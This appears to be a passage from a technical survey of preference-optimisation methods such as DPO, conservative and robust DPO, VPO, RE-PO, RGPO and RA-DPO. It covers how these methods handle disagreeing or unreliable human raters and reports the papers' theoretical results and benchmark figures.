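Shirali and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover the average reward from pooled data that don't record who gave each verdict. To see why, suppose that every rater in the two-answer example favours A by 0.114 units, instead of splitting 60% to 40%. A still wins about 53% of the verdicts, so no number of verdicts can distinguish this population from the original one. But the answer with the higher average reward is A in this population and B in the original, so no method can identify it correctly in both.

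The earlier example, in which half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, is a simpler case, because their verdicts on pairs look like those of indifferent raters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each person judges only one pair, the verdicts can't reveal the mix of tastes, even with infinitely many people. Choices among three answers can, under certain assumptions about the rewards. For example, hardly anyone in the split pool will choose a medium answer over both a short and a long one, while indifferent raters would choose each about a third of the time.

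Knowing who gave each verdict helps, but methods such as DPO that train the language model directly still face a limit. Suppose one rater of every type judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater picks A over B are e raised to the difference between that rater's rewards for A and B. Multiplying these odds across raters gives the odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B, so the unanimous verdicts can be used to estimate the sum of the raters' reward differences. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that learns the model with the highest average reward, after the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it trains only on unanimous pairs.

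They then prove that, with more than three types of rater, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the right model must discard every pair on which raters disagree. This can waste almost all the data. If three raters favour A by 2 units and two favour B by 10, all five agree only about once in 590 votes, and nearly always on B. The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the loss depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models. It doesn't rule out methods that first build a separate reward model for each type of rater.

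These results are a strong theoretical argument for training on one person's preferences, because a rater with stable tastes avoids all of these problems. But one person can also judge by different standards at different times. If Maria wants thorough answers when she is rested and brief ones when she is busy, and the data don't record which she was, her verdicts mix two sets of rewards and the same problems apply.

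### Whose preference was intended

Calling a result a reversal assumes we know which preference the model was supposed to learn. In the example where 60% of raters favour A, DPO makes A more likely, and most people get the answer they prefer. That succeeds if the goal is to follow the majority, but not if it is to achieve the highest average reward. Likewise, someone who trained a model on one social group's ratings might not accept a judge from another group as the test of improvement.

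Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average. A person's verdicts depend only on differences between their rewards, so adding a constant to all of those rewards changes none of the verdicts. A sensible rule for combining people's rewards should therefore give the same ranking after such a change. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does this. Equal weights are the natural choice unless there is a reason to count some people more.

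In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 10 means that the rater almost never picks the other answer. It doesn't measure how much the choice matters to them. Someone may choose British spelling every time without caring much about it, yet hesitate over medical advice that could affect their health. Averaging these rewards would give more weight to the spelling. So the minority that favours B by 10 units is more consistent than the majority, but it may not have more at stake.

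Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater could repeat their own verdicts every time, so checking raters for consistency would not reveal the misunderstanding. The developer should then write a clearer question before deciding how to combine the answers. If the raters understood the question in the same way and still disagree, they may have different values, and it would be wrong to treat the less common view as an error.

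With only one rater, the disagreement is between the recorded verdicts and what that person would want on reflection. *BA-DPO* proves that if every rater's bias towards a feature increases by some amount and the true value of that feature decreases by the same amount, the probability of every verdict stays the same. The data can therefore show that Maria favours long answers more than Tom does, but not how much of their shared preference for length is a mistake. With Maria's data alone, even that comparison is impossible, and only Maria can say whether she really wants the extra detail.

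## Methods that correct for unreliable raters

Standard DPO treats every recorded preference as equally reliable. Several methods try to correct for unreliable raters by changing the loss, weighting the raters or choosing which pairs to train on. Each needs information that a preference pair alone doesn't contain, such as how often labels are flipped, the number of votes or the rater's identity, so not all of them work with a single rater.

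### A flip rate in the loss

The simplest correction assumes a flip rate, e, and trains on both possible verdicts for every pair. This is conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* credits to a 2023 note by Mitchell. With the margin m defined as before, its loss is

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m).

For a single verdict, this loss is lowest when σ(m) equals 1 − e. With an assumed flip rate of 0.1, the target margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and a larger margin raises the loss. Conservative DPO therefore has a finite target, as IPO does, which helps even if the rater makes no mistakes.

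Conservative DPO in effect adds a second round of flips to the data instead of undoing the first. If a rater prefers A 90% of the time and the flip rate is 0.2, the recorded verdicts favour A 74% of the time. Ordinary DPO fits a preference of 74%. Conservative DPO with the correct flip rate fits 64% (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), which is further from the rater's true preference of 90%.

*Provably Robust DPO* proposes subtracting the second term instead of adding it:

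[−(1 − e) log σ(m) + e log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

If e is the true flip rate, the average of this loss over the noisy verdicts equals the DPO loss on clean verdicts. In the example, robust DPO recovers the 90%. The table gives the preference for A that each method would fit if the developer guessed a different rate.

| Assumed flip rate (true rate 0.2) | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
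| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 60% | no finite answer |

Robust DPO fails when the assumed flip rate exceeds the share of verdicts that went against A, here 26%, because its loss then falls without limit as the margin grows. Setting the rate too low is safer, since it only leaves some flips uncorrected. Neither method changes which answer the model learns to favour, so neither can correct the model on a class of prompts where most verdicts are wrong.

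With one verdict per pair, no verdict on that pair goes against the recorded winner, so any positive flip rate is too high for the pair taken alone. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to DPO's multiplier σ(−m), so at a flip rate e of 0.2 the multiplier never drops below a third, and training keeps pushing the model towards the recorded winner even when that label is wrong. The method depends on many similar pairs outweighing the flipped ones, and with a few hundred varied pairs from one person it could easily make memorised errors worse. Conservative DPO instead subtracts e, which brings the multiplier to zero at the target margin and reverses it beyond that.

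*Provably Robust DPO* tested both methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The team flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test was close to an ideal case for robust DPO, because the flips were artificial, the task involved only one trait, and the classifier that scored the reviews had also supplied the original preferences. The correction doesn't restore the information lost to the flips, so according to the paper's theory, robust DPO still needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for detecting a weak preference.

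### Votes and scores as targets

A single flip rate treats an obvious choice and a close one alike. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use votes to set a separate target for each pair. If v₁ people prefer the first answer and v₂ the second, the target preference is

(v₁ + 1) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2).

A vote of 101 to 9 gives a target of 91%, and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 52%. The loss has the same form as conservative DPO's, with each pair's own target in place of 1 − e.

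Cho and colleagues trained on pairs of Reddit comments, using each comment's score as its number of votes. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with their SFT versions on 805 general instructions. The table gives the win rates, which have standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 51.6% | 35.0% |
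| Conservative DPO, flip rate 0.3 | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.3 | 49.9% | 26.6% |
| VPO | 57.1% | 55.4% |

VPO did best with both models, but the votes may not have contributed much. With Llama, ordinary DPO made the model far worse than its SFT version. Conservative DPO with a flip rate of 0.3, which does not use votes, closed about six-sevenths of the gap between DPO and VPO. With Pythia, VPO led DPO by about one point, which is within the noise.

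Robust DPO had the best results on the film reviews but the worst with Llama. Cho and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it, which may explain part of the difference. But they also found that DPO's margins kept growing in the Llama experiment, and Robust DPO would be expected to make that worse because it pushes harder on every pair.

If a rater judges each pair once, every vote is one to nil, so the VPO target is always two-thirds and the method is the same as conservative DPO with a flip rate of one-third. VPO offers more than this only if the rater judges pairs repeatedly or records how strong each preference is.

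Cho and colleagues tested recorded preference strength with GPT-4 as the only rater. GPT-4 had scored answers from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of s as 2ˢ votes. A one-point lead therefore gives the higher-scored answer a target probability of about 67%, and a three-point lead about 89%. On prompts from the training data, VPO beat the SFT model 57.4% of the time, while DPO beat it 50.1% of the time. On the general instructions, VPO also had the higher win rate, 56.9% to DPO's 53.9%, but after a correction for answer length DPO led by 58.1% to 56.6%.

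This experiment does not show that GPT-4 would choose an answer with a one-point lead two times in three. A person's scale could be calibrated against repeated judgements. The flip rates from the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would suggest targets of about 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". Those figures are rough, but they come from the raters' own judgements.

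### Estimating reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability, η, the probability that the rater's recorded verdict is correct, while the model trains. The data must show who judged each pair, but one verdict per pair is enough, and the flip rate need not be known. With DPO as the underlying method, training proceeds as follows.

1. Give every rater a starting reliability of 0.9.
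2. For each pair in a small batch, take p = σ(m), the probability that the current model gives to the recorded verdict. Combine it with the rater's reliability to get a confidence, w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
3. Train on the loss −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m). This is conservative DPO with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each pair.
4. Move each rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average confidence in that rater's verdicts in the batch, then start the next batch.

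At the beginning every margin is zero, so p is 0.5 and the confidence in each verdict equals the rater's reliability. If the model later learns a general preference, with a margin of 2 on similar pairs, a new verdict that fits the preference gets a confidence of 0.99, and one that contradicts it gets 0.55. If the rater's reliability has fallen to 0.6 by then, the contradictory verdict gets 0.17.

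The push towards the recorded verdict is proportional to w − σ(m). For the contradictory verdict, the push is 0.43 from the rater with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.05 from the rater at 0.6, compared with 0.88 in ordinary DPO. When a rater's reliability is above one half, the confidence is always higher than the model's own probability, so low confidence weakens the push without reversing it. RE-PO therefore mostly ignores suspicious verdicts instead of correcting them. Cao and colleagues describe low confidence as reversing the direction of training, which isn't quite right for these raters.

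The main test with real raters used MultiPref, the dataset with 227 identified annotators. Cao and colleagues also trained on two datasets that don't identify raters, treating each dataset's verdicts as one person's. The table gives length-corrected win rates on a standard conversation benchmark. Label smoothing is the idea behind conservative DPO. Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), is a loss that removes the influence of extreme outliers without needing a flip rate.

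| Training data and method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| No rater identities, DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| No rater identities, label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| No rater identities, robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| No rater identities, Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| No rater identities, RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| MultiPref, RE-PO | 31.8% | 41.1% |

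On MultiPref, RE-PO beat ordinary DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama. The gains were similar with a different AI judge, at 2.7 and 4.1 points. They may have little to do with telling raters apart, because RE-PO also gained 7.0 and 3.3 points on the data without rater identities, where it could estimate only one overall reliability. A run on MultiPref with a single shared reliability would have shown whether telling raters apart helped, but RE-PO was compared there only with ordinary DPO.

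That is encouraging for someone with one rater, since the method seems to work without a group. In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues added random errors to one simulated rater's verdicts, and the method's reliability estimates closely tracked the true values. The gains depend on the settings, though. With Mistral, changing the starting reliability from 0.9 to 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 lowered the score from 35.5% to about 31%, which erased more than half of the gain over ordinary DPO (28.5%). A person with a few hundred pairs would have trouble finding the best setting.

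RE-PO also measures how predictable a rater is, not how careful. If Maria always picks the longer answer, the model soon predicts her choices and her estimated reliability approaches 1. Suppose instead that she thoughtfully prefers short answers except on medical questions, which make up ten of her 300 pairs. Those ten choices then look like mistakes, and if the model favours the answers she rejected by a margin of 2, RE-PO would halve their influence on training.

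### Estimating reliability before training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each rater's reliability before training starts. Their method, RGPO, needs several raters to judge the same pairs of answers. For each rater, it keeps a table of how often that person would vote for the first answer, the second or a tie, given each possible true verdict. It uses the tables to infer the true verdicts, updates the tables from those verdicts, and repeats until the results settle. It drops pairs whose most likely true verdict is a tie. The DPO loss then gives the remaining pairs more weight when the reliable raters agree.

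For Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, RGPO had a length-corrected win rate of 38.3%, compared with 35.6% for DPO. When Huang and colleagues tested RGPO's two parts separately, the new labels alone gave 37.5% and the weights alone gave 35.8%. The weights' narrow range limited their effect. Under the scaling formula in the paper's comparison of weighting methods, they run from 0.5 for an evenly split pair to 0.88 for a unanimous one.

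The new labels changed the data much more, raising the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% under equal voting to 29% under RGPO, so DPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Part of the benefit may come from discarding unclear pairs. To test this, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs in which raters had reported the least confidence, which raised DPO's score only to 36.1%. This suggests that the estimation step helps more than simple filtering, though they did not test a random subset of the same size.

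Another result makes it harder to attribute the gain to knowing the raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as a separate person. RGPO still improved DPO with Llama, from 28.8% to 31.8%. However, they found consistent differences in scoring between positions, so the positions may partly correspond to real people.

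The two methods also score the same 227 MultiPref raters very differently. RE-PO places most of them close to 1, while RGPO gives them an average of 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. RGPO averages a rater's accuracy over three possible verdicts, including ties, which are easy to get wrong. Its lowest scores mostly belong to people who judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. A low score from either method is therefore weak evidence that someone is a bad rater.

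### Careless raters and dissenters

Both methods assume that each pair has one true verdict, which makes a rater with different tastes look the same as a careless one. Suppose most of a group prefers warm answers. Tom shares that taste but flips 40% of his verdicts. Maria cares only about accuracy, never makes a mistake, and picks the same answer as the group on 60% of pairs. Each matches the group 60% of the time, so a method that compares them with the group would give both a reliability of about 0.6.

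RGPO's tables of votes can show that Tom favours whichever answer comes first, or that he avoids ties, but they can't show that Maria's disagreements follow a pattern. Accurate answers appear first about as often as second, so her disagreements look like random errors. A method would have to use the content of the answers to detect the pattern. *BA-DPO* does this for visible features such as length, although it can't show whether the pattern is a mistake.

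A consistent minority can fare even worse. In the earlier pool, 70% of raters want short answers, 30% want long ones, and each rater is 90% consistent. If they judge only by length, the best fit under RE-PO's assumptions gives the minority a reliability of 0.1 or lower. Each of their votes for a long answer would then count as evidence for the short one. Real datasets are rarely so divided, and the high scores on MultiPref suggest that most of its raters agreed with the model's general preference. But the benchmarks behind these results use an AI judge with one set of preferences, so they can't measure whether training served the dissenters less well.

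Showing raters the same pairs twice would quickly distinguish Tom from Maria. Out of 25 repeated pairs, Tom should choose the same response both times on about 13, and Maria on all 25. Neither RE-PO nor RGPO requires repeats, and few datasets contain them.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

Filtering by agreement is simpler than estimating reliability, since a developer only has to keep the pairs on which most raters gave the same answer. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested this filtering against a random subset of the same size, a control that such studies often lack. Their models classified social media posts as sexist or not sexist. Six annotators had labelled each post, and the majority label served as the chosen answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 692 test posts, with F1 averaged over the two labels.

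| Training pairs for DPO | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Highest-ranked half, mainly by agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Highest-ranked 30%, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Unanimous pairs only, small sample | 554 | 0.800 |
| Three-to-three splits only | 665 | 0.653 |

The top 30% of pairs matched the full dataset, but this doesn't establish that filtering helps, because the result for the random half shows that the task doesn't need all the data. The team made five comparisons between filtered and random subsets of equal size, using three models and two datasets, and found no significant difference in any of them.

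Filtering can even make a model worse when data are scarce. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 554 pairs, unanimous pairs gave an F1 of 0.512, against 0.543 for a random sample (p = 0.03). The difference disappeared when the selected pairs kept the full dataset's mix of agreement levels. The unanimous posts were probably too easy to teach the model about borderline ones. A rater who throws out every difficult comparison could run into the same problem.

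The three-to-three splits show that label quality still matters. Their majority label is arbitrary, and training on them made GPT-4o worse than before any fine-tuning. The small number of pairs doesn't explain this, because training on 554 unanimous pairs raised the score to 0.800. But on the two smaller models, training on the splits did no worse than training on the small unanimous sample.

This was a classification task with two possible answers, so the findings may not apply to pairs of long answers. SFT scored 0.820 on the same data, level with DPO, as it did in the earlier paraphrase task.

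### Checks on a single rater

Agreement filtering and RGPO can't be used when a single rater has judged each pair only once, so the rater has to supply more information. The most direct way is to have the rater judge some pairs twice and estimate the flip rate from how often the two verdicts match. If they match on 40 of 50 repeated pairs, the estimated flip rate is 0.11, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.19. That estimate is good enough for conservative DPO but risky for robust DPO, where overestimating the flip rate can remove the limit on the margin.

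Judging every pair twice would be wasteful. Suppose a rater with a flip rate of 0.2 has time for 400 verdicts. If the rater judges 400 different pairs, those verdicts are worth about 144 error-free ones, as calculated earlier. If the rater instead judges 200 pairs twice and keeps only those with matching verdicts, about 136 pairs remain. Only 6% of these pairs have the wrong verdict, but they are worth about 106 error-free verdicts.

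RE-PO's confidence scores could help a developer choose which pairs to show the rater again. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the task was to reply with a single category number. The chosen answer gave the right number and then rambled through a series of unrelated problems, while the rejected answer gave the same number and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.04 probability that this verdict was correct. A developer could show the rater the 30 verdicts with the lowest probabilities again, mixed with ordinary pairs and without the earlier choices. If Maria confirms her preference on the medical questions, it is an exception worth keeping. If she reverses it, the first verdict was probably a slip. The rater would make the decision, whereas RE-PO reduces the pair's influence in both cases.

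Attention checks are pairs with one plainly bad answer, placed among the other pairs to catch careless clicking. A rater who flips 20% of all verdicts has about a 99% chance of failing at least one of 20 checks. But a rater who makes mistakes only on close pairs will pass all of them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a rater judges close pairs accurately.

Consistency checks also miss a bias that the rater repeats every time. To detect it, the developer needs a trusted sample of verdicts, which could be the rater's own after a slow second reading or those of someone whose judgement the rater accepts. Suppose a second reading changes ten of 50 verdicts, and nine of those changes favour the shorter answer. If the changes were random, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time. More likely, the rater favours longer answers when reading quickly,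 and none of the flip-rate corrections would fix that.

Iterative label refinement uses comparisons to revise the SFT data instead of using them in a DPO stage. The model proposes a new answer to a prompt, the rater compares it with the existing demonstration, and the winner becomes the demonstration for the next round of SFT. At a flip rate of 0.2, the better answer wins four comparisons out of five. A flipped verdict leaves the worse answer in the data, but it doesn't train the model against the better one, as DPO would. Because the model never trains against the losing answer, even when the verdict is correct, the approach makes most sense when the original demonstrations are poor.
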